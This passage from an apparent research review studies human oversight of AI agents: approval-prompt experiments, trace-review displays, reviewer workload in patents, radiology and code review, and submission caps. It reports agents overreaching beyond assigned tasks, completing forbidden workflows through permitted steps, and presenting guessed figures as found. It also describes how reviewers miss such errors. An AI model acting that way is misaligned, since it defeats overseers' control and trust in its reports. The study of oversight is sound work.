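In this experiment, "overreach" means any action outside the assigned task, whether or not it is harmful. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad of the help. But some approvals contradicted what people had said shortly before. The rule-writers were asked to approve 56 overreaching actions that they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

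The middle group's results suggest that cutting harmless prompts may not by itself improve decisions. The AI model removed eight harmless prompts, so seven of the remaining ten concerned overreach. People in this group refused no more of those seven than people who saw all 18 prompts. However, 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so removing some could still help a developer who faces hundreds.

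### Giving the reviewer more to go on

An approval prompt usually shows only the next step, which can hide the combined effect of several steps. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent builds a file from the full invoice records. The prompt to send that file to the auditor shows a permitted recipient and an ordinary file name. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what people need to see to catch such cases.

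Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer was assigned one of four displays, with 20 people per display. The simplest gave a short description of the action, and the second added the action's exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third, but used one statement to explain the pending action's effect in light of the relevant earlier steps.

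| | Bad requests refused | Sound requests refused | Median time, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 |

Hossain and colleagues also recorded wrongly refused requests, so their results can show whether people got better at telling bad requests from sound ones or just became more willing to refuse. Both seem to have happened. Between the first display and the last, d′ (the ability to tell the two apart) rises from about 1.3 to 1.8, and c (reluctance to refuse) falls from about 0.8 to 0.2. If people had only become more willing to refuse, catching 76% of the bad requests would have meant refusing about 29% of the sound ones, twice the actual figure.

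Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. Between the last two displays, the adjusted approval rate for bad requests fell by 7.9 points, but the 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) ran from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. Stating the combined effect made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps; people approved 7 of 30 with either display.

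People refused 45% of the bad requests even with the simplest display, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but half of the requests in this experiment were bad, and people check more carefully when problems are common. A display that works well in this experiment may help less when a reviewer sees only one bad request a month.

### Faster and more confident, with the same errors

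More information can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and records its actions step by step in a trace.

In the first study, people used the existing display while the agent worked. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated the child's price because it could not find it, and only three participants noticed.

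The second study tested three summaries of the trace. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, though a reasonable process can still contain a wrong number.

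For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. People judged eight finished answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

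The published averages imply that those two extra correct judgments came from people no longer rejecting two correct answers, and that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. The study was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, and the confidence estimate is also imprecise.

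The checklist's design may help explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly said it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Hossain and colleagues' display instead used an independent record of the agent's actions and never stated whether an action broke the rules. Participants in the browser study could also repeat the task themselves, and many did, but few people would do that for routine work.

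### Fewer, larger decisions

Better prompts take longer to read. At 200 prompts a day, the simplest display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would take about 54 minutes and the most effective one about 111. Developers are unlikely to spend nearly two hours a day on permissions, so showing more information at every prompt would probably make them skip more of it. With only 20 prompts a day, they could spend nearly three minutes on each decision in the same 54 minutes.

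Zhong and colleagues propose one way to decide when to interrupt the user. Their experimental file system lets the agent keep working and holds its changes aside for the user to review together at the end. It interrupts the user only for sensitive access that nobody can undo, such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the system as without it, and with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, leaving three for the user to catch in the final review.

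Hossain and colleagues suggest blocking clear violations automatically and sending a person the cases where the evidence is incomplete, with a note of what is missing. Approving the plan should also count as one of the larger decisions, since users already seem to think more carefully about plans than about prompts.

None of these experiments tested whether reviewers catch more of the same errors in 20 larger reviews a day than in 200 prompts, so the evidence for grouping decisions is indirect. Grouping also has risks. People in the browser study spent an average of about four minutes on each finished answer and still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. Reviewers could easily approve a list of 300 changed files at the end of a session without reading it. A team that groups decisions therefore needs to keep each group small enough to read, and to show the reviewer what has changed, what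 can't be undone, and an independent record of what the agent did.

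## Workplace records of workload and error

Most people in the experiments on AI agents worked for a single session and had little to lose from a mistake. Workplace records cover skilled people doing their own jobs, often for years, with patients or customers depending on the result. The records can also be large enough to show changes in rare errors that a laboratory experiment would need thousands of volunteers to detect.

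The main weakness of workplace records is that workload isn't assigned at random. A busy shift may also bring different cases and different staff, or fall at a different hour. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) gives a British example. Researchers found higher death rates among patients admitted to hospital at weekends, and others used the finding to argue for seven-day working. But patients admitted at weekends are also more seriously ill, and the researchers had warned against assuming that the extra deaths were avoidable.

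Time per item can mislead in the same way. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, cite evidence that radiologists make more errors on the scans they spend longest on. The likely reason is that difficult scans take longer and lead to more errors, so the correlation doesn't show that radiologists would make fewer errors by working faster.

Records also tend to count what a computer logs, such as how long a review took or which button someone pressed, and these logs don't show whether the reviewer missed something. For instance, hospital prescribing software warns doctors about possible drug interactions and logs each warning they dismiss. If doctors who get more warnings dismiss a larger share of them, they may have stopped reading the warnings, or their hospital may have set the software to warn about trivial risks, in which case most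 of the dismissals are correct. To tell which explanation is right, someone has to go back and judge which warnings mattered.

### Patent examiners with less time per application

US patent examiners search earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. The Patent Office expects examiners in higher pay grades to work faster, so each promotion cuts the time allotted per application by about 10 to 15%. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions to study what happens when the same examiner has less time for each application. Their data covered more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners.

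The table shows the hours allotted in one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher examiners' grant rates were than their rates at the lowest grade in the table.

| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate | Rise after allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
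| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

An examiner who granted 60 of every 100 applications at GS-7 would therefore grant about 70 to 79 at GS-14, with roughly half the time to review each one.

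Time is a plausible cause for several reasons. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same examiner at other grades, so the pattern cannot come from some examiners always being more lenient. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a small group working on the same technology, so promoted examiners should not receive better inventions. Examiners are promoted after different numbers of years, so the effect of promotion can be separated from that of experience. The rules on overtime and bonuses do not change with promotion.

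The last two promotions also let examiners sign off some or all of their decisions without a senior colleague's review, which could increase grants regardless of the time allowed. But 6.6 points of the 10.3-point rise in the grant rate came before examiners gained any of that authority.

Frakes and Wasserman looked for sudden changes in the grant rate and found that it jumped when examiners were promoted and otherwise tended to fall as they gained experience. This pattern is hard to explain by examiners gradually becoming more lenient over their careers.

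Examiners with less time also searched less for prior art, as measured by the share of a patent's citations to earlier work that came from the examiner rather than the applicant. They were less likely to reject an application as obvious. Such rejections take especially long because the examiner often has to piece together several earlier inventions and explain why combining them would have been obvious.

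A higher grant rate does not by itself mean more mistakes, because junior examiners with plenty of time might have been rejecting good applications. Frakes and Wasserman therefore looked at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application. After promotions that cut examination time, the patents that examiners granted in the US were less likely to succeed abroad. Some of the extra grants were probably errors, but the foreign decisions differ too much from the American ones to show which. Both foreign offices granted only 44% of the US patents in this comparison.

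The direction of the errors is probably due largely to the law. An application is presumed valid, so an examiner who cannot state a reason for refusing it has to grant it. Rejecting an application requires a search and a written argument, while granting it requires almost no explanation. Many review teams work under a similar rule. In Medicare's WISeR programme, for example, approval is quicker because only refusals need a clinician's review. If approval needed the longer justification, hurried reviewers might raise more false alarms instead.

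This is the best evidence from real work that professionals given less time per item scrutinise it less and approve more. It does not show how far the example team's hit rate would fall when a review shrinks from 3 minutes to 108 seconds, because patent examiners work on an application for many hours and the records give the hours they were allotted, not the hours they used.

### Radiology errors on long and busy shifts

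Hospitals can measure errors more directly than the Patent Office, because a second radiologist often reads the same scan. When the two readings differ in a way that could affect the patient, radiologists call the difference a major discrepancy.

Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe an analysis by Hanna and colleagues of 2.9 million examinations. Major discrepancies were more common on longer shifts and on shifts with more examinations, and were concentrated late in the shift. With so many examinations, chance is an unlikely explanation. But longer shifts also tend to include more examinations, and a night with many scans may be one with many serious accidents, so the effect of volume alone remains uncertain.

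Ruutiainen and colleagues studied 8,062 scans read by ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. About 2% of the reports from the last two hours of a shift had a major discrepancy, compared with 1% earlier. The trainees worked overnight, so the last two hours fell in the early morning, when people are sleepy even if they haven't been busy.

Evidence on whether the time of day affects error is mixed. Patel and colleagues found in 2020 that radiologists made more errors on body CT scans during overnight assignments than during the day. In the English breast-screening programme, readers called back slightly more women for further tests when they read the mammograms in the evening, but the proportion of cancers they found did not reliably vary with the time of day. A randomised trial in the same programme found no sign that readers' vigilance declined within a batch.

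Growth in workload is easier to document than its effect on accuracy. In *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*, Bruls and Kwee (2020) examined evenings, nights and weekends in one month of each year at a large Dutch hospital. They weighted each scan by its complexity and the time it required, and report that the workload quadrupled between January 2006 and January 2020 while the number of on-call radiology staff stayed the same.

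Most of that increase depends on the first year in the series. The weighted workload jumped from 6,187 units in January 2006 to 15,172 in January 2007, then rose more gradually to 24,584 in 2020. A change in record-keeping could explain such a large jump. Measured from 2007, the workload grew by 62%, even though the number of scans fell by 8%, because CT scans replaced simpler X-rays. Counting scans alone would have missed this growth. Bruls and Kwee did not measure errors, so their records cannot show whether patients were harmed.

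### Reading the same scans before and after work

Researchers can control for differences in cases by showing the same kind of scan to rested and tired radiologists. These studies are tests rather than workplace records, but the radiologists are tired from a real day's work.

In one study, Krupinski and colleagues asked 20 radiologists and 20 trainees to look for fractures in 60 cases before and after a day in the clinic. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader will rate a randomly chosen abnormal case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. The area fell from 0.885 to 0.852, a drop of just under 4%. At those rates, readers would rank 115 of every 1,000 such pairs wrongly at the start of the day and 148 at the end.

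The area under the curve does not depend on where a reader sets the criterion, so the change points to a loss of sensitivity rather than a greater reluctance to report fractures. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, d′ fell from about 1.7 to 1.5. This loss is modest and much smaller than the differences in criterion that researchers find in laboratory experiments when targets are rare.

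Other tests by related groups, also described by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, gave different results depending on the task and the readers' experience.

| Readers and task | Accuracy when rested | Accuracy after work |
|---|---|---|
| 40 radiologists and trainees, fractures | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| 22 trainees, lung nodules on CT | 79% | 75% |
| 22 experienced radiologists, lung nodules on CT | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
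| 20 radiologists, major fractures in patients with several injuries | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| 12 radiologists and trainees, bone X-rays after a night shift | 0.926 | 0.806 |

The test of major fractures compared two groups of people, so a difference in skill could have hidden a real effect. The other tests compared people with themselves. By far the largest decline followed a night shift, which combines work with lost sleep, so it is poor evidence about a reviewer who slept well and has checked 120 items by mid-afternoon.

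None of these tests varied the amount of work done during the day. They compared the beginning of a shift with the end, so they cannot show whether readers would have been more accurate after handling half as many patients. The researchers also did not test whether the people who felt most tired made the most errors.

### Emergency reports corrected on the same shift

At Shanghai General Hospital, junior radiologists write the first report on each emergency scan, and a senior radiologist checks every report before release. Wu and colleagues analysed 8,338 reports by 14 junior radiologists on 19 day shifts and 18 night shifts. They counted only corrections that could affect treatment or cause controversy, not changes in wording.

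Seniors corrected 25.1% of the reports by day and 21.9% at night, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Juniors handled an average of 26.1 reports an hour by day and 20.2 at night.

| Period | Reports per hour | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 am to 11 am | 30.3 | 28.9% |
| 11 am to 4 pm | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| 8 pm to 2 am | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| 2 am to 8 am | 10.3 | 19.0% |

Within both shifts, the busier period had more corrections. This fits the idea that items per hour matter more than time on duty, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the lighter load helps explain the lower rate late at night. But load per hour is at most part of the explanation. The early morning and the evening were equally busy, yet their correction rates differed by 6 points. Corrections also fell less after 2 am, when the load dropped by two-thirds, than after 11 am, when it dropped by about a fifth.

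Staffing could also be part of the explanation. Seniors corrected 61% of one junior's reports by day and 50% at night, compared with 13% and 4% of another's. Differences this wide make the results for any period depend heavily on who was working.

A more basic problem with these figures is that the seniors who made the corrections were working through the same shift and may also have been tiring. A correction requires the junior to make an error and the senior to notice it, so the correction rate can fall while more errors get through. Suppose juniors make errors in 30% of reports throughout the night, and seniors catch 80% of those errors early on and 65% later. The correction rate falls from 24% to 19.5%, while the share of reports released with an error rises from 6% to 10.5%.

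Wu and colleagues say that nobody changed any of these reports again after the senior's review. This is mildly reassuring, but it could also mean that nobody checked them again. A fresh reader would have to check a sample of reports from each period, without knowing when they were written, to tell whether the first reports had improved or the reviews had weakened. Any team that judges its work by the number of corrections its reviewers make would need the same check.

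### Slower code review after firms adopt AI agents

Records of AI-assisted work are most plentiful in software development, where computers log every proposed change and every comment on it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. They wanted to know whether AI tools that speed up coding also increase the amount of finished software.

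The firms most eager to adopt AI may be better managed or growing faster, so simply comparing firms with and without it would be misleading. Chen and Stratton instead use difference-in-differences, which relies on firms having adopted the tools at different times. Suppose a firm starts using AI agents in March and its average time to approve a code change rises from 20 hours to 35, while the average at firms without agents rises from 20 to 24 over the same months. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 11 hours. Anything that affects all the firms equally, such as a holiday, cancels out.

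The method assumes that without the agents, approval times would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Chen and Stratton argue that this is reasonable because when a firm adopts agents depends partly on how long its legal checks, security approval and pilot projects take. The assumption would fail if firms tended to adopt agents when they reorganised their teams or took on harder projects.

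The August 2026 version of their paper found that agents increased pull requests by 23% but did not reliably increase finished work. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the November version's main estimates.

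| Measure | Change after a firm adopted AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Tasks finished | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Length of the active review | +58.5% |
| Total time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

The table does not give the length of the queue, but a standard result in queueing theory gives a rough estimate of its growth. The average number of items waiting equals the number arriving per hour multiplied by the average wait in hours. With 36% more pull requests each waiting 60% longer, the number awaiting a reviewer would slightly more than double.

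Firms responded by moving people's time into review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. This shift has limits, because 83% of reviews came from people who already knew the code, and a firm cannot quickly hire more people with that knowledge.

Woodruff had written earlier the same week that most overloaded teams end up approving changes without reading them, but he withdrew the claim after seeing these results and now concludes that the typical firm responds by reading harder. The figures support the retraction better than the new conclusion. Review labour and lines of code grew by almost the same percentage, so reviewers seem to have spent about as much time on each line as before. If they had spent 58.5% more working time on each of 35.7% more pull requests, review labour would have more than doubled. The longer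 "active review" therefore probably includes time the reviewer spent waiting for the author to revise the code.

### Whether the slower reviews caught the errors

The findings so far are about speed. Longer reviews with more comments could mean that reviewers are catching a larger share of errors, or only that there are more errors to catch. Suppose a team used to receive 100 pull requests a week, ten of them faulty, and caught eight of the ten. It now receives 136, 24 of them faulty, and catches 16. Reviewers send back a larger share of the pull requests and write more comments, but they catch 67% of the faulty ones instead of 80%, and eight get through each week instead of two.

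The bug reports are evidence against a fourfold rise in misses at the typical firm. Developers and customers would probably have noticed such a rise, but the number of reports per developer did not change significantly, and the estimate was a slight decrease. Since each developer was producing more code, this also suggests that known bugs per line fell.

A count of bug reports is still a weak measure of missed errors. Some faults take months to surface, so recent adopters may not have found theirs by August 2026. Developers with an AI agent may fix a small bug without reporting it. Woodruff notes that the data do not include service outages, and that firms paying for Jellyfish may be more disciplined than most. The records make a collapse in review quality unlikely at these firms, but a moderate fall in the hit rate could have gone unnoticed.

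Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 software repositories before and after AI agents began contributing code. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as one would expect if developers were starting to approve agents' work out of habit.

But Awan also examined 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, and their reviews changed in much the same way, so the change can't simply be attributed to agents. After allowing for this wider trend, the largest change once agents arrived was in pull request descriptions, which became 77% longer. Developers also did somewhat more testing.

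A real effect might not show up in the comparison if developers in the other repositories were using AI tools privately, since their reviewing habits might have changed for the same reason. Reviewers may also have become more permissive because the code had improved or because developers had tested it better before submitting it.

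## Surveys and case reports from overloaded teams

Software logs can show that reviews became faster or more permissive, but they rarely show why. Surveys and interviews help because reviewers can describe the pressures they work under, though they can't count the errors they missed. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then collected 2,590 survey answers there in July and August 2026. They do not name the company. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the work as an intern there.

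Most of the interviewees were among the heaviest reviewers in two large code repositories. The survey went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code, and about 9% of them answered. The busiest developers may have had no time to reply, or may have been the most eager to complain, so the percentages are a better guide to the respondents than to the company as a whole.

### What makes code review harder

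Among developers who had worked before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. The table lists some specific problems. Its last two columns also come from developers who could compare the two periods.

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
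| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Several interviewees blamed developers who submitted code they had not read. One recalled asking why a change worked as it did and being told that the AI had written it that way and the developer had left it. Reviewers also used to decide how closely to check a change based on who had written it. One interviewee said every pull request now needs the scrutiny due to an intern's work, because even a trusted colleague may not have looked at the code. These reviewers have lost an informal way to sort changes by risk, and they now have more changes to review.

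The improvement in descriptions fits Awan's finding that they became much longer once AI agents arrived. But interviewees complained that AI-written descriptions often left out the reason for a change.

More than half of the respondents said review drained them more than before, and a similar share said they had less patience for it. These answers are good evidence of strain but do not show how many more errors reviewers missed. They also seem to conflict with Chen and Stratton's records, which imply that reviewers spent about as much time on each line after their firms adopted agents. Both could be true, since a reviewer may need more time per line to understand a change that is three times as long and whose author can't explain it.

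Interviewees complained of repeated mistakes, ignored comments and authors who wasted their time, but survey respondents said that all three had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the heaviest review loads may see more of these problems. One of the two repositories the interviewees came from also contained a lot of old code, which AI tools handle badly. A manager who listened only to the most overloaded reviewers could therefore get the wrong idea of everyone else's work, even if those reviewers described their own accurately.

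### Why using AI to review did not go with keeping up

Four in five respondents had used AI to help them review, and most of those had used it at least half the time. Of the users, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet people who used it more did not report less difficulty keeping up, and those who had used it at all reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not (correlation 0.16).

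The most likely reason is that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI. One interviewee built a review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews. If AI saves a developer two hours a week, cutting 15 hours of review to 13, that developer will still report more trouble keeping up than a colleague who has five hours of review and doesn't use AI. So the survey can't show that AI review saves no time, but it is evidence that adopting it doesn't eliminate the problem.

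AI review also creates work. More than half of respondents said that its comments missed important issues or were too long or complex at least half the time, and 28% said that the comments were hard to verify that often. The reviewing left to people may also be more demanding. Developers agreed, by 71% to 14%, that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and whether the change solves the right problem.

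In a study by Newman and colleagues, nearly half of the developers often worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. The developers suggested useful ways to handle the other main problems with AI review, such as inaccurate comments, but none for this one.

### The remedies developers preferred

Respondents chose the two most helpful remedies from those they had used or seen in use. This gives common remedies an advantage, so the last column shows the third column divided by the second. These ratios are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

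| Remedy | Used or seen in use | In the top two | Top-two share among those who had used or seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Someone writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Changes must be ready before review starts | 41% | 15% | 37% |
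| The system blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| The team assigns more people or hours | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Reviewers get training or sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% | 83% |
| Meetings or messages promote better review habits | 22% | 3% | 14% |

The two most popular remedies give authors more work. Reviewers may favour them partly because the work isn't theirs, and an author facing the same deadlines can skip a self-review as easily as a reviewer can skim. One engineering manager told the interviewers that he asks authors to run an AI review before submitting, then runs it again himself to check whether they did.

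Training scores surprisingly well in the last column, but only about 80 respondents had come across it. Anyone who had seen only two remedies would have had to choose both, and teams that offer training may be better run in other ways. Extra staff or hours ranked low in this list, but in a separate question about personal habits, setting aside more time tied for first with being selective about what to examine within a change. Most of the habits in that second list scored too close together to rank reliably.

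None of these ratings measures how many errors reviewers caught. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that people finding a remedy helpful does not show that it works. The survey is most useful for choosing which remedies to test.

### Apache DataFusion limits open contributions

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they have less control over their review queue than a company does. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports a growing queue at Apache DataFusion, a database query engine he helps maintain. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

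Lamb used to feel that the project owed every contributor a review, because preparing a pull request took a lot of effort and showed commitment. Now a short instruction to an AI agent can produce a pull request, so the reviewer may work much harder than the author.

The maintainers made several changes:

- Contributors without permission to merge code can have only three pull requests open for review at a time.
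- The project declines work from agents that no person meaningfully oversees.
- Maintainers close pull requests more readily when prolific authors ignore comments or paste in an agent's unedited replies.
- Automated tests run on the contributor's own computing allowance rather than the project's.

After the last change, the wait for tests to start, which had exceeded seven hours on some days, fell to minutes. Computing time is easy to transfer because one machine can run the tests as well as another, but people who understand DataFusion's code are much harder to find elsewhere.

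Lamb also asks authors for changes far more often. One submission had more than 1,200 lines of changes, and after several rounds the project merged a version with 191. This takes up the reviewer's time at first but leaves a change that a person can check. Lamb picked these examples to make his case, so they do not show how often such persistence works.

The number of open pull requests was still climbing on 1 December. It might have climbed faster without the new rules, but we can't tell from a single project with no comparison. The limit of three items per account is weak because it doesn't restrict the number of accounts, so 167 accounts can fill a queue of 500. Closing a weak submission also frees its author to send another.

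Overload has also affected the reviews themselves. Lamb says maintainers increasingly approve pull requests seemingly only because an agent approved them. He now tries to recheck approved changes before they are merged.

### arXiv caps monthly submissions

arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before formal peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to screen what comes in. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The second figure came with almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

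Submissions rose again that month, up 4% from September to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge the cap by, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The count also doesn't measure how long papers waited for a moderator.

A monthly cap per person can easily have little effect on the total. If 900 of 1,000 submitters send one paper a month, 80 send two and 20 send five, the total is 1,160, and a cap of two removes only 60. If the number of submitters then grows by 10%, the total reaches 1,210, higher than before the cap. Some of the 60 will also come back in later months, because authors can wait.

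Authors can also get around the rule, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting, which a researcher working alone can't do.

### Who bears the cost of an entry limit

The monthly cap mainly affects prolific researchers, whether their papers are good or bad. Avasthi (2026) objects that the time volunteer moderators have now determines how much science enters the record. Rejected papers also count toward the cap. This is hard on authors whose papers are unusual but sound, but it makes sense for rationing moderators' time, because a moderator has to look at a paper to reject it.

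Other limits apply to newcomers. Since January 2026, first-time submitters to arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Before that, an email address at a recognised research institution was enough. DataFusion's limit similarly exempts people who already have permission to merge code.

An open-source project that shuts out newcomers may lose little code in the short run. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which casual contributors made up almost half of the contributors to popular projects but wrote less than 2% of the changes. But a project also finds its future reviewers among newcomers. The paper cites another analysis of 294 repositories, which estimated that AI-generated contributions had lowered the acceptance rate for one-time contributors' work by about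 18%. Worse submissions and more suspicious reviewers could each explain some of that fall.

A project can instead set conditions on the work. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that they generally did not reject AI-written code outright. They wanted a limited change, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Newcomers can meet these conditions, but checking them still takes reviewers' time, and an AI can also write a convincing reason for a change.

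*Flow-by-Flow* gives a theoretical argument for limiting how much work enters review. If review load grows by 30% a year and capacity would otherwise stay fixed, doubling the team's capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth of the load works better, and the paper lists limits per submitter as one way to do it. But these limits slow growth only if the number of submitters stops growing. Otherwise they lower the load once, and it starts growing again from the lower level.

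A cap on the total admitted to review would protect reviewers more reliably, but the excess submissions would have to wait. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes estimating each submission's demands from countable features, such as pages and references, and making submitters wait if they go over the cap. This avoids spending review time on deciding what to review, but it is just as likely to delay an urgent, important submission as a trivial one of the same length.

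Adding reviewers sometimes works, at least for a while. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. According to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026), the association tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, so the number of papers per member fell by about a third. With 75,000 authors, the conference had a large pool of potential reviewers, whereas DataFusion needs people who know its code. These figures also don't show whether the conference's new reviewers judged papers as well as the old ones.

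An organisation that runs its own AI can limit entry more easily by producing fewer drafts. The example team would reach a utilisation of 0.8 if it accepted 480 drafts a day instead of 1,000. Its reviewers would have time to check them, but the people awaiting the other 520 decisions would have to wait or get an answer another way.

### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

The American health insurer Cigna seems to have made review a formality through its own procedure. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) used internal documents and interviews with former officials to describe PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that let company doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds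 on each.

One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. At 1.2 seconds each, that would take 20 hours. At the 3 minutes the example team needs for a proper check, it would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

These figures are strong evidence that the doctors did not examine individual patients' records. They do not show how many of the denials were wrong, since some may have followed correctly from the insurer's coverage rules. Finding out would require reviewing a sample of the files. The case is also not good evidence about fatigue, because a well-rested doctor using the same procedure would have seen no more of the file.

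Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed rest on a misunderstanding of how and when it uses PxDx (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). In a court filing, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reports that he removed three plaintiffs because, by Cigna's account, PxDx had not processed their claims. The ruling did not decide whether Cigna had acted lawfully.

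By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can cover a class of patients. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027, more than four years after the article. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

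Cigna's doctors and the US patent examiners both favoured the easier verdict. For a Cigna doctor that meant refusing thousands of claims with a few clicks, while for an examiner it meant granting the patent, so if the two groups erred, they did so in opposite directions. Two cases are not enough for a general rule, but they suggest that an organisation should check which verdict takes less work before predicting which errors a hurried reviewer will make.

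### Legal tests of meaningful review

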